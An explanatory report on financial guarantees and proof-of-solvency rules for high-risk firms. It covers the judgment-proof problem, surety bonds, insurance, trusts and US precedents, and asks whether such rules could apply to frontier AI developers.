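# Financial guarantees and proof of solvency for high-risk firms, and their use for frontier AI developers

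## Why liability fails when a firm cannot pay

A financial-responsibility requirement is a legal duty to show in advance that one can pay for harm or clean-up one may cause. For example, a mining company posts a bond before it digs, and a tanker owner files proof of insurance. Any arrangement that satisfies the duty, from a bond to the firm's own promise, is a guarantee. Guarantees exist because the usual legal remedy for harm is to sue afterwards, which can recover no more than the defendant owns at the time of judgment.

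### Limited liability and thin companies

Most dangerous businesses run as companies with limited liability. The company is a legal person separate from its owners, who can lose only what they invested. This lets people invest in ventures they do not manage without risking their homes, but it also means that accident victims can normally collect only from what the company owns. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and hold shareholders or a parent company liable, but victims cannot count on it.

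Owners can largely control how much a company owns. *Environmental Liabilities* (Stephenson 2006), US Government Accountability Office testimony on abandoned mines, describes a technique that asset-protection advisers commonly recommend. A subsidiary in a risky trade transfers its valuable equipment and patents to its parent or to a safer sister company, leases them back, and spends its remaining cash on rent and salaries. If a large liability then arises, creditors can generally reach only what is left in the subsidiary. Transfers intended to defraud creditors are unlawful, but creditors generally have only four years to challenge them, and polluters often know about a clean-up liability more than four years before they have to pay for it.

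Borrowing can have a similar effect, because secured lenders are paid before accident victims in a bankruptcy. In the model in *Strategic judgment proofing* (2006), a fixed amount of secured debt gives the owner a stronger incentive to take precautions than the same amount of junior debt or outside equity. But the owner takes on too much secured debt, which reduces care.

A company can also cease to exist. *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd, 2001) reviewed US practice and found that bankruptcy, dissolution and abandonment were "disturbingly common" ways of escaping environmental costs. Escaping them is easier when the harm appears slowly. If contamination takes twenty years to show, the owners may have sold the assets and distributed the proceeds before anyone can sue.

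### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell, is the standard analysis. It defines a party as judgment-proof when the party cannot pay in full the damages a court could award. Even a company worth billions is judgment-proof against a harm that costs more than the company has.

Two separate things go wrong. Victims go unpaid, which is a problem of compensation. And the firm, knowing that it can never lose more than it owns, takes too little care beforehand, which is a problem of incentives. In the model that Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, set out, a party chooses its level of care, *x*, to minimise

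*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*y*, *h*)

where *x* also stands for the cost of that care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of harm given that care, *y* is the party's assets and *h* is the size of the harm. Society would want it to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. The two expressions differ only when assets are smaller than the harm.

Suppose an accident would cause $100m of harm, and precautions costing $600,000 a year would cut its yearly chance from 2% to 1%. Suppose also that liability is strict, so the firm owes damages whether or not it was careful. The precautions are worth buying because they reduce expected harm by $1m a year, but whether the firm buys them depends on its assets.

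| Firm's assets | Expected yearly cost without care | Expected yearly cost with care | What the firm does | Victims' shortfall after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m or more | $2.0m | $1.0m + $0.6m = $1.6m | Takes care | None |
| $80m | $1.6m | $0.8m + $0.6m = $1.4m | Takes care | $20m |
| $40m | $0.8m | $0.4m + $0.6m = $1.0m | Takes no care | $60m |

A firm that can pay in full takes precautions because they cost $600,000 a year and save it $1m in expected damages. A firm with $40m would save only $400,000, so it does not take them, and society is $400,000 worse off each year as a result. The precautions are worth their price to a firm only if it has at least $60m, since the expected saving is 1% of its assets. A firm with $80m therefore takes care, but its victims would still be $20m short if an accident happened. Because a guarantee large enough to secure careful conduct may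 be too small to compensate everyone, a rule-maker has to decide which of the two aims it is for.

Limited assets also distort the firm's decision about whether to operate at all. If the $40m firm is careless, it faces expected damages of $800,000 a year. It will run any business that earns more than that, including one that earns $1m while imposing $2m of expected harm on its neighbours. Shavell gave the example of an electric utility with $100m in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it ignores losses above $100m.

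The size of this problem depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, so care eliminates its expected damages instead of halving them. Our $40m firm would therefore spend $600,000 on precautions to avoid $800,000 in expected damages, but a firm with less than $30m would not. Shavell proved more generally that low assets reduce care by less under negligence than under strict liability. However, victims of a careful firm get nothing under negligence, and courts must be able to determine what proper care would have been.

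A firm that could not pay for an accident in full has slightly more reason to spend money on precautions than its limited assets suggest, because in a bankruptcy that money would have gone to its victims anyway. The economist T. Randolph Beard raised this objection in 1990. Trout (2025) reports it in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, an analysis of insurance for AI companies, and agrees with Shavell that it matters little when accidents are improbable. In the example above, it moves the dividing line from $60m to $59.4m.

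The $40m firm will not solve the problem by buying insurance voluntarily either. Full cover at a fair price would cost it at least $1m a year, and 60% of that premium would pay for losses it would otherwise leave with the victims. This is the case for making insurance compulsory. If the law makes the firm buy $100m of cover, and the insurer can see whether it takes precautions, the fair premium is $2m for a careless firm and $1m for a careful one, so the firm spends $600,000 on precautions to save $1m. If the insurer cannot see the precautions, it must charge the same premium either way and the firm has no reason to take them. Compulsory cover would then also remove the $80m firm's reason to be careful, because its own money would no longer be at stake. Shavell concluded that, where insurers cannot observe care, requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets may work better than compulsory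 insurance, although it shuts out poorer firms whose activity is worth its risks.

Shavell suspected that legislators require guarantees mostly to compensate victims, but he thought the better reason was to give firms an incentive to be careful, since lawsuits are an expensive way to deliver money. In one survey of the US tort system, victims received 42% of what defendants paid. Victims' own insurance or a public fund can fill the gap in compensation, but neither gives the firm any reason to be careful. Direct safety regulation does make firms more careful, within the limits of what the regulator knows, but a firm that has complied with every rule still does not pay for the harm that remains.

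The argument for guarantees mainly concerns harm to people who are not the firm's customers. Customers who understand a product's dangers will pay less for it, which gives even a poor firm a reason to make it safer. Shavell argued that financial-responsibility requirements tend to do more harm than good in that case. Strangers buy nothing from the firm, so they cannot give it the same reason to improve safety by paying less.

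### Clean-up costs and accident damages

Guarantees cover both debts that a firm is certain to incur and debts that it may never incur. When a landfill closes, for example, someone must cap it, replant it and monitor the groundwater. This work is foreseeable from the day the landfill opens, and an engineer can estimate the bill. The landfill may also poison a neighbour's well, but nobody knows in advance whether or when that will happen, who will be harmed, or how much it will cost. Boyd observed that firms typically guarantee the first kind of debt with bonds and the second with insurance.

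Many predictable debts still go unpaid. Boyd cites a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) study in which 37 of 40 medium-sized waste-disposal firms had closure obligations larger than their net worth. Stephenson reported that cleaning up 63 mining sites on the federal priority list would cost an estimated $7.8bn at most, of which taxpayers would bear $2.4bn. A guarantee for such debts is at least easy to specify, because the site and the work are known and the authority that holds the bond can see whether the firm has done the work.

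A sum fixed in advance from an engineer's estimate suits the refilling of a mine much better than it suits the damages from an explosion. Any estimate of accident damages is a guess about a range of possible losses, the worst of which may be many times the average. Payment usually waits until a court has decided who caused which harm. The claimants may number thousands, and some of them may not yet know that they are ill. Under US hazardous-waste rules, the guarantee for closing a site covers the normal costs of closure and aftercare but, as Stephenson noted, not clean-up after an accidental release. Operators must separately show that they have liability cover for injury and property damage to third parties.

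### Surety and insurer

Four parties appear in nearly every scheme. The firm carries on the risky activity. The authority, usually a regulator, requires the guarantee and often holds it. The guarantor commits its own money to cover the firm's obligations, although some rules let a wealthy firm act as its own guarantor. The victim is whoever is harmed, which may be the public in the case of an abandoned mine.

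The two main types of guarantor differ in who ends up bearing the loss. A surety promises the authority that it will pay or perform if the firm does not, up to a maximum called the penal sum, and the firm must then repay the surety. If a mining company abandons $10m of restoration work, the surety pays and then pursues the company for $10m. An insurer bears the loss itself in exchange for a premium, and can claim repayment from the policyholder only for any share the policy leaves with the policyholder, such as a deductible.

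A surety loses money only when the firm cannot or will not pay, so it studies the firm's solvency. According to Boyd, bond prices tend to be a simple percentage of the sum guaranteed. An insurer pays whether or not the client is solvent, so it must assess how likely an accident is, and its prices vary much more with the client's conduct. The distinction is not sharp, since insurance companies sell many surety bonds.

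This is the main reason a bond designed for clean-up may work badly for accidents. Its price depends much more on the firm's credit than on its safety, so a rich and reckless firm can get one cheaply. And the surety's right to repayment loses much of its value when the accident ruins the firm. Suppose a surety had guaranteed the full $100m for the $40m firm above. After the accident, the surety could recover at most $40m from the firm and would lose the other $60m. It would have acted as an insurer for that $60m without pricing the risk as an insurer would.

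A guarantee only replaces the limit set by the firm's assets with one set by the guarantor's. An insurer facing claims larger than its capital is also judgment-proof.

### The precedents, and why AI developers

Most precedents for requiring firms to show they can pay come from US federal law. Boyd lists requirements for coal and hardrock mines, landfills and hazardous-waste sites, underground petrol tanks, injection wells, offshore oil platforms, ships carrying oil or hazardous cargo, and nuclear power plants. Commercial rocket launches carry a similar duty, as does driving a car, on a smaller scale. The rules for mines and landfills are mostly relevant to clean-up, while those for tankers, reactors and rockets are more relevant to sudden harm to strangers.

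The question now concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, largely because American politicians are turning to liability to govern them. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. It remains unsettled how much a developer would have to pay, as opposed to the business using its model. Some proposals would shift more of the liability to developers. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The model bill summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) goes further, with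 strict liability for catastrophes such as 100 deaths or $1bn of property damage. The institute, an advocacy group, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence. That may well be right, but strict liability is also the rule under which a lack of assets most weakens a firm's incentive to take care, and the bill's listed provisions do not require developers to show that they could pay.

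Trout points out that the judgment-proof problem arises for a company with large assets only in very large catastrophes. Weil (2026), a law professor who favours compulsory insurance for developers, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the largest harms AI systems might cause greatly exceed the companies' liquidation value, and that judgments above that value "deter nothing". Much of the risk also falls on third parties who never agreed to it, as when a model attacks the computers of a company that is neither its developer nor its user. Developers have little reason to buy cover for such losses voluntarily, and the supply of cover is also in doubt. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers pulling back from AI risks.

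## Deciding who must give a guarantee and for how much

A law that requires guarantees must set an amount, and the right amount depends on the law's aim. In the earlier example, the firm needs access to $100m to pay victims in full, but $60m is enough to make it spend $600,000 a year on precautions.

### The case for asking less than the full harm

A careful firm with $60m would still leave its victims $40m short after an accident, because precautions make the accident less likely without reducing the harm it does. The same kind of gap appears with any single precaution of this kind that benefits society, meaning one that costs less than the harm multiplied by the fall in probability. To have reason to buy the precaution, a firm must stand to lose an amount equal to the cost divided by the fall in probability (here $600,000 divided by 1%, or $60m), which is always less than the harm.

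Real firms choose among many precautions, and how much a firm must have at stake before a precaution is worth buying differs for each one. A cheap alarm might be worth buying for a firm with $5m at stake, while the last worthwhile safety measure might require $95m. Care in Shavell's model therefore rises with the firm's assets until they equal the harm. A regulator also seldom knows what each precaution costs and achieves. If it did, it could order firms to take the worthwhile ones.

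A higher sum also has a drawback, since it shuts out firms that cannot meet it. Suppose the careless $40m firm earns $3m a year before it pays for accidents and imposes $2m of expected harm. Society is $1m better off with the firm, and would lose that $1m under a rule that firms must own $60m. If the firm earned only $1m, the same rule would save society $1m. The best minimum depends on how many firms of each kind there are, but Shavell proved that it is always below the full harm. A firm with slightly less than $100m behaves almost as well as one with $100m, so admitting it does almost no damage, and some of the firms admitted will be worth having. The best minimum is higher if firms can raise more capital to meet it.

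Compulsory insurance lets a poor firm stay in business by paying a premium. Under most of the statutes Shavell examined, a firm can count its own assets towards the required sum and insure only the shortfall. The table applies an asset rule and an insurance rule to two of the firms in the example.

| Rule | Firm with $40m | Firm with $80m |
|---|---|---|
| Must own at least $60m | Cannot operate | Takes care; victims $20m short after an accident |
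| Assets plus insurance of $100m; insurer sees precautions | Takes care; victims paid in full | Takes care; victims paid in full |
| Assets plus insurance of $100m; insurer cannot see precautions | Takes no care; victims paid in full | Takes care; victims paid in full |

To reach $100m, the poorer firm buys about $60m of cover. If the insurer can see the firm's precautions, taking them saves the firm $600,000 in premiums and $400,000 in its own expected losses, so it takes them. If the insurer cannot see them, the firm saves only the $400,000, which is too little to make it careful. But the careless firm now bears $2m a year in premiums and expected losses, which equals the harm it imposes, so it will give up a business that earns only $1m. The $80m firm stays careful even when the insurer sees nothing, because it insures only $20m and keeps nearly all its own money at stake, unlike a firm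 that must insure the whole $100m.

Shavell proved that the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care, but that either may be better when they cannot. In one of his examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100 however much care people take, so it is worth having only for people who gain more than 10 from it. Two-thirds of people gain 5 and the rest gain 15. An asset minimum must reach 50 to deter the first group, and it then also excludes everyone in the second group who owns less than 50. Requiring insurance of 100 means a premium of 10, which deters the first group and admits anyone in the second who can pay it.

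In the opposite example, people own either 20 or 50 and gain at most 13 from the activity. A precaution costing 2.49 cuts the probability of harm from 15% to 10%. It saves the richer people 2.50, so they take it, but it saves the poorer people only 1, so they don't. An asset minimum of 50 keeps the poorer people out. An insurance requirement would have to exceed 86.66 to do the same, and the premiums would then leave the richer people with too little at stake to take the precaution. This result depends on the precaution being worth barely more than it costs. Where accidents are rare and premiums small, premiums would seldom reduce a firm's stake enough to change its conduct.

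The case for requiring cover for less than the full harm is weaker for companies than for individuals. An individual may be unable to afford the premium for an activity that is worth its risks, but a firm can often borrow against its expected income. Shavell concluded that the law should require cover for the full harm if firms can borrow in this way and insurers can observe how much care firms take. Boyd recommended a similar standard for pollution, with cover up to the "maximum realistic environmental cost".

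The best requirement also depends on whether precautions make accidents less likely or less severe. Kim and Koh studied precautions that reduce severity in their 2019 reply to Shavell, *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, and found that excluding judgment-proof parties altogether can then be the best policy. Suppose containment equipment would reduce a loss from $200m to $100m. A firm with $50m would lose everything in either case, so it has no reason to buy the equipment, and requiring it to hold $70m would not change that.

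### Clean-up estimates

US mining regulators base the size of a guarantee on the estimated cost of restoring the land, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Financial Assurances for Reclamation* (2016). Companies generally have to provide the guarantee before they start work. The regulator reviews the amount periodically and releases the guarantee when the restoration is complete. For surface coal mines, the bond must be large enough for the regulator to carry out the restoration plan itself if the company defaults, with a minimum of $10,000 per permit.

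Such estimates can be badly wrong. Boyd reports that the bond for the Zortman-Landusky metal mine rose from $750 an acre in 1982 to $37,000 in 1998. In Pennsylvania, restoring abandoned coal land cost an average of $6,200 an acre, but the average bond was $730. By 1986, nearly a decade after Congress passed the federal surface-mining law, 67% of the acreage under bond in the state remained unrestored. Some methods for setting bonds left out water pollution, which is common at abandoned mines and can last for decades.

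Part of the problem is that firms often supply the estimate, and a lower estimate means a cheaper guarantee. GAO witnesses told Congress in 1986 that states were accepting mine operators' figures uncritically. An EPA study that Boyd cites found that 89 of 100 landfill operators had underestimated their closure costs, by $450m in total, or about $5m per site. Some of these may have been honest mistakes, but honest mistakes should include overestimates too. Boyd recommended that certified outsiders audit the estimates. Authorities also need evidence before they raise a bond. In 1999, a federal appeals court refused to accept the Forest Service's increase in one mine's bond without a trial, because there was evidence that conditions at the site had not worsened.

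### Fixed sums

Auditing is much easier if the law sets one sum for a whole class of activity. Under 40 CFR 264.147, the federal rule on liability cover for hazardous-waste sites, every operator must have cover of at least $1m per sudden accident, such as an explosion, and $2m a year in total. Operators of landfills, waste ponds and land-treatment sites must also have $3m per gradual accident, such as a slow leak, and $6m a year. These minimums do not include legal defence costs. An operator can use the same cover for a group of sites, so the required sum does not rise with the number of sites.

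A schedule can partly reflect danger and still be easy to check. For ships, the sum depends on size, type and cargo. For offshore oil facilities, Boyd reports a range of $10m to $150m, depending on location and the largest plausible spill. The first major ship spill after Congress tightened the rules in 1990 caused $90m of damage, but the ship's guarantee was for $10m. In most fields, the firm still owes any damages above its guarantee. But federal law generally limits a shipowner's liability for a spill to the same sum as the guarantee, unless the owner was grossly negligent or broke safety rules. When the limit applies, a low sum leaves victims or a public fund to bear the rest, even if the owner could pay it.

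Federal oil and gas leases show that a fixed minimum can lag far behind costs and that politics can change it sharply. Before 2024, a company could cover all its federal wells in one state with a $25,000 bond, or all those in the country with a $150,000 bond. The average nationwide bond covered 295 wells and came to $671 a well, according to government figures reported by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a campaign group. Boyd's 2001 review put the average cost to states of plugging an abandoned well at $5,400, eight times as much.

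In 2024, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which runs the leasing programme, abolished nationwide bonds. It also raised the minimum to $150,000 for a single lease and $500,000 for a statewide bond, according to the Conservation Lands Foundation's *BLM Oil and Gas Regulatory Review*. Operators originally had until June 2026 to increase their statewide bonds, but BLM moved the deadline to June 22, 2027 in its *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds*. In June 2026, the government published a proposal, *Oil and Gas Leasing* (Federal Register, 2026), to restore the pre-2024 minimums. The statewide minimum would return to $25,000, according to BLM's *Interior Advances Revisions to Oil and Gas Leasing and Waste Prevention Rules*, and the government asked for comments on whether to bring back nationwide bonds.

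According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the federal government, BLM argues that the new bond amounts put serious financial barriers in front of small operators and that the surety market did not remove them. BLM would instead review bonds every five years and raise them case by case. Boyd reports that environmental bonds cost roughly 1% to 3% of their amount each year, so a $500,000 bond would cost $5,000 to $15,000 a year. The barrier is therefore probably highest for firms that sureties reject or ask for collateral, and those firms are also the most likely to leave wells unplugged.

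Fixed sums also lose value through inflation unless someone raises them. Boyd found that some wells bonded in the 1940s and 1950s might still be operating under their original bond amounts, because some states exempted existing bonds from later increases.

### Maximum probable loss

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the amount of the guarantee separately for each rocket launch, because the danger varies too much between rockets and launch sites for one amount to suit them all, and a launch has no restoration plan whose cost could be estimated. It bases the amount on what it calls the maximum probable loss. eCFR's *Financial Responsibility*, a regulation in the federal government's online code, defines this as the greatest loss "reasonably expected" to result from a launch. A loss meets that standard if its probability is at least one in ten million for injury and damage to third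 parties, or at least one in 100,000 for government property and personnel.

The FAA estimates losses from a launch by simulating tens of thousands of ways it could go. It values each casualty at $3m and bases its allowance for property damage on the number of casualties. If the simulations show a one-in-ten-million chance of third-party losses of $100m or more, the maximum probable loss is $100m. The launch company does not have to insure against a possible $1bn disaster if its probability is below one in ten million.

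The company never has to insure more than $500m of third-party claims or $100m of claims for government property. The limit is lower if the world insurance market does not offer that much at a reasonable price. In practice the required cover is often about $100m, according to the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), a report by advisers drawn mostly from industry.

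Above the required insurance, the federal government may pay successful third-party claims up to a further $1.5bn in 1989 dollars. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) put this layer at $3.1bn in 2017 dollars and noted that Congress must first appropriate the funds. SpaceNews reported that the defence bill of December 2024 extended the arrangement's expiry from September 2025 to September 2028. One reason for the arrangement is that the United States is already liable under two space treaties for damage its launches do to other countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). The $500m limit on required insurance does not rise with inflation as the government's layer does. If it had done so since 1989, it would have passed $1bn by 2017.

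This arrangement covers victims' losses well beyond what the company could insure, but it weakens the company's incentive to be careful. The company pays no premium for the government's layer of cover, and a rich company that could otherwise lose billions of its own money is largely protected from that loss.

The probability thresholds thus determine how the cost of an accident is split between launch companies and taxpayers, and it is not clear that the FAA has set them correctly. GAO found that the FAA had adopted a new simulation method without re-examining the thresholds. The FAA had also not updated the value of a casualty, which GAO warned could make the required insurance too low. FAA officials told GAO in 2021 that the figure should be $5m. The 2024 committee wanted to keep it at $3m and change the third-party threshold to one in a million. In the example above, the new threshold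 would leave the risk of the launch unchanged but cut the required insurance from $100m to $40m, shifting the next $60m of losses to taxpayers.

The committee also complained that the method was opaque, because the FAA had refused to give the committee full access to its contractor's reports. With those reports, outsiders could check the calculation. The method also depends on a model that links each kind of failure to a loss, and without one a threshold of one in ten million would be guesswork. The need for such a model is a serious obstacle to using the method for frontier AI.

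### Exemptions and splitting

Lawmakers often exempt small operations to spare them the expense, although small firms are the most likely to be judgment-proof. Offshore oil facilities, for example, need no guarantee if their worst spill would be 1,000 barrels or less. Some small mines were also exempt in 1999, when the US National Research Council recommended requiring guarantees even from most operations under five acres. The law requires federal agencies to consider how to reduce the burden of their rules on small businesses. In 1998 a court overturned new bond rules for metal mines because the agency had not done this properly.

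Exempting small firms gives larger ones a reason to split up. A company with ten dangerous sites can put each in its own subsidiary, and every subsidiary may then fall below the limit. Boyd reports a 1990 study by Ringleb and Wiggins, who concluded that firms' desire to avoid liability had increased the number of small US corporations by 20% between 1967 and 1980. It is hard to separate the effect of liability from other changes by comparing two years, and the study concerned liability in general, not exemption limits, but the incentive is the same. Firms have also exploited other kinds of gaps. Some mine owners converted federal land to private land because state bond requirements were lower. A Canadian company used exemptions in the waste rules to abandon a site in Tacoma, Washington, leaving $4.3m of clean-up costs.

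A limit based on the danger of the activity is harder to avoid. Launch companies, for instance, need cover for each launch, however small the company is. Such a limit can still fail if an operator splits one large hazard into several small ones, so the authority needs to add together all the hazards under common control.

### The Superfund mandate

The broadest US requirement for firms to prove they can pay has barely been used. The Superfund law of 1980, which governs the clean-up of contaminated sites, required the EPA to make businesses that handle hazardous substances show that they could pay for contamination. The EPA was to choose the industries and sums according to risk, starting with the most dangerous industries. When Stephenson testified in 2006, the agency had made no progress for nearly 25 years, which it blamed on competing priorities and a lack of funds.

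The delay left large gaps in the other rules. Some mining waste fell outside the hazardous-waste rules even though it could be very expensive to clean up. BLM's guarantee requirements did not apply to mines on private land. Businesses that produced hazardous waste but did not treat or store it, such as metal-plating works, generally needed no guarantee for contamination they had caused.

Environmental groups went to court to force the EPA to act. In 2009 the agency chose metal and mineral mining as the first industry to cover, and in January 2017 it proposed a rule. That December it decided not to issue the rule, arguing that modern mining practices and existing federal and state programmes had already reduced the risk. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2019. In December 2020 the EPA also declined to issue rules for electric power, chemical manufacturing, and petroleum and coal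 products. Forty years of delay cost the firms nothing, because Congress had left both the choice of industries and the amounts to the agency and had set no minimum to apply in the meantime.

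## Choosing the form of guarantee

Most US rules let a firm choose among several forms of guarantee for the same sum. For coal mines, regulators held $10.2bn of guarantees in 2017, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018). Surety bonds made up 76% of this ($7.8bn). Another 12% was collateral that mining companies had deposited with the regulator, such as cash or letters of credit, and the remaining 12% was self-guarantees. The mix varied widely by state. Kentucky held no self-guarantees, but they made up 63% of North Dakota's total. Each form puts a different party's money at risk, which largely determines who has a reason to check on the firm.

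### The life of a surety bond

Suppose an oil company needs a $50m bond to guarantee that it will plug its offshore wells and remove its platforms. It sends a surety its accounts, a description of the work and the bond wording that the authority requires. The surety's underwriters, who decide which risks to accept, look at the company's debts and cash flow, its record of finishing such work and how long the guarantee will last. Sureties prefer a defined job with a clear end. An association of state mining agencies made this point about polluted mine water, which is a poor fit for a bond because it may need treatment indefinitely.

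Before the surety issues the bond, the company signs an indemnity agreement that obliges it to repay the surety. Sureties often ask a parent company, or the owners of a private firm, to sign too. The agreement usually lets the surety demand collateral later if it begins to doubt that the company could repay. The power company Vistra, which had $987m of surety bonds outstanding at the end of 2025, describes its duty to repay sureties in *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts.

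The bond's price depends mostly on the company's credit. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which leases offshore oil and gas fields for the federal government, lists 2018 bond prices by credit rating in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* of a proposed rule. The table applies one price from each of the analysis's four rating classes to the $50m bond. It assumes the company provides any collateral as a letter of credit, for which a bank charges 1.75% a year.

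| Company's credit rating | Premium rate | Yearly cost without collateral | Collateral | Yearly cost with collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A− or better | 0.5% | $250,000 | None | $250,000 |
| BBB+ to BBB− | 1.5% | $750,000 | $5m | $837,500 |
| BB+ to B− | 3% | $1.5m | $17.5m | $1.81m |
| CCC+ or worse | 7% | $3.5m | $37.5m | $4.16m |

In the third row, the letter of credit adds about $306,000 to a premium of $1.5m. Cash collateral could cost more. If the company deposits $17.5m with the surety at 4% interest, when it could earn 8% by investing that money in its own business, it gives up $700,000 a year.

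Later figures suggest higher prices for weak companies. BOEM estimated that its 2024 rule would require $6.9bn of additional guarantees, according to the law firm Troutman (2024). BOEM put the yearly compliance cost at $573m, about 8% of that sum, according to Opportune's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2026), a consultancy study favourable to the offshore industry.

Even so, the 2018 premiums look low for the risk. BOEM used the terms in the third row for companies rated B−. Between 1981 and 2020, an average of 8.73% of these companies defaulted within a year, according to the Department of the Interior's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026). If every default cost the surety the full $32.5m not covered by collateral, the surety's expected loss would be $2.8m a year, compared with a premium of $1.5m.

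Sureties must therefore expect most defaults to cost them much less. Opportune counts 12 offshore companies that went bankrupt after mid-2016 with $8.4bn of clean-up obligations. Only about $109m of this was left with no company responsible for paying it, because reorganised companies, buyers, co-owners and former owners took on almost all the rest. Buyers accept clean-up obligations because they get oil with them. Nobody would have that reason to take over a court judgment for an accident, so a surety guaranteeing accident damages could not count on other companies to take on the debt.

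If the company defaults, the authority makes a claim and the surety either pays or, if the authority agrees, arranges the work itself. If removing the platforms costs $80m, the surety owes only the $50m penal sum, and the authority must pursue the company for the other $30m.

The company pays a premium every year until the authority releases the bond, but the surety may want to cancel sooner if the company's finances worsen. Under federal hazardous-waste rules, a surety must give 120 days' notice before it cancels. If the company has not supplied another guarantee within 90 days of that notice, it is in default and the surety has to pay, so a surety cannot avoid paying by cancelling when it expects a bankruptcy. Federal coal rules go further. During the bond's term, they bar a surety from cancelling cover for land the company has already disturbed.

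A surety that cannot withdraw from a bond can still ask for more collateral, which may hurt a struggling company. The offshore producer Cox owed about $8m in unpaid bond premiums when it filed for bankruptcy in May 2023. According to Opportune, its sureties had been pressing for higher premiums and more collateral as the market tightened. Each surety had good reason to protect itself, but any cash Cox deposited as collateral was money it could not spend on plugging wells.

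### Letters of credit and trusts

With a letter of credit, a bank takes the surety's place. It promises to pay when the authority presents the documents listed in the letter, typically including a signed statement that the firm has defaulted. A letter of credit usually pays faster because the bank checks only that the documents match the letter, while a surety can investigate the claim and dispute whether the firm defaulted. But the authority can lose the money by presenting the wrong document or missing the expiry date. Hazardous-waste rules reduce the risk of missing the expiry date by making letters renew automatically unless the bank gives 120 days' notice. If the bank gives notice and the firm does not find a replacement, the authority can draw the money.

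At BOEM's rate of 1.75%, a $50m letter of credit would cost $875,000 a year, less than half the cost of the bond for a company rated B−. That price is realistic only for a firm to which the bank would lend $50m. The bank treats the letter as a possible loan, so it reduces how much else the firm can borrow. It may require a weak firm to deposit the full amount in cash, whereas the surety in the example required only 35%. If the bank has to pay the authority, it recovers the money from the firm, so it monitors the firm's solvency much more closely than its safety.

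A funded trust doesn't depend on a guarantor because it already holds the money. The firm pays cash or securities to a trustee, usually a bank, which releases them for the clean-up or returns them when the firm has finished the work. Keeping $50m in a trust costs the firm $2m a year in lost earnings, on the assumptions used for cash collateral. Because of this cost, regulators often let firms pay in gradually, but then the trust is underfunded if the firm fails early. For example, a firm making ten yearly payments of $5m has put in only $20m if it fails after the fourth.

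Trusts suit costs that continue indefinitely. If treating polluted water costs $1m a year and the trust earns 4% after inflation, a fund of $25m can pay for it out of income. Pennsylvania and the federal coal programme in Tennessee both let mining companies set up trusts for water treatment.

Opportune wants offshore guarantees to start at the discounted value of the future work and grow as the work approaches. For one group of offshore properties without a large company among their current or former owners, it values the obligations at $227m, against a government estimate of $2.3bn, partly because it discounts over the decades before the work is due. Discounting makes sense for a trust that will earn interest until then, but it works for a bond only if the work isn't needed sooner. If the company fails next year and someone has to plug the wells at once, the surety will owe only the discounted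 sum.

### Insurance and captive insurers

A liability insurer pays people whom the firm has harmed, up to the policy limit, after a settlement or a court judgment. The dates a policy covers can matter as much as the limit. An "occurrence" policy covers harm that happens during the policy period, even if the victim sues ten years later. A "claims-made" policy covers only claims made during the period, so the firm has to keep renewing it to stay covered for past harm. A claims-made policy is therefore of little use to victims of a slow leak who fall ill after the firm has closed.

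Insurers have more grounds than sureties or banks for refusing to pay. The policy may exclude the type of accident that occurred, or the firm may have made false statements in its application. Rule-makers can remove some of these defences where the policy serves as a guarantee. US hazardous-waste rules, for instance, require the insurer to pay even if the firm is bankrupt, and to pay any amount within the deductible and then recover it from the firm. The insurer can cancel the policy only by giving the authority 60 days' notice.

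An insurer has more reason than a surety to prevent accidents, but it may still do little to prevent them. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, notes that monitoring is expensive and that competitors can copy one insurer's safety research or advice without paying for it. Trout argues that these obstacles are much smaller in US nuclear insurance. Insurers there pool their money in a single organisation, American Nuclear Insurers, so they do not compete for liability business. The organisation regularly sends specialist engineers to inspect reactors and shares their recommendations with the operators. The example is encouraging, but a strict federal regulator also oversees the reactors, so it is hard to tell how much the insurers contribute.

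A large firm may prefer to set up its own insurer, known as a captive. The firm provides the captive's capital, pays it premiums and keeps any profit. If the authority does not accept captives, an ordinary insurer can issue the policy and pass the risk to the captive, a practice known as fronting. The ordinary insurer must then pay victims even if the captive cannot.

A captive brings in outside money only through insurers that share its risk. Suppose it has $20m of capital and writes a $100m policy for its owner. If it buys $80m of reinsurance (insurance for insurers), it can pay in full. Without reinsurance, it can pay only $20m plus any premiums it has saved, all of which came from its owner. Even the $20m may be unavailable if the captive has lent it back to its owner. An authority therefore needs to examine the captive's investments and reinsurance as well as its policy limit.

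Several firms can also own an insurer together. US nuclear utilities own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which insures their plants against property damage. According to the rating agency AM Best, NEIL aims to hold enough to pay for two losses at the full policy limit, and employs engineers to help members prevent accidents. It can also charge each member up to ten times its yearly premium after a large loss, although it has never done so. The possibility of this charge gives members a stake in one another's safety that the owner of a single-firm captive does not have. Members must have an investment-grade credit rating (BBB− or better) or post collateral, so that NEIL can collect the charge.

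### Promises from parents, former owners and the firm itself

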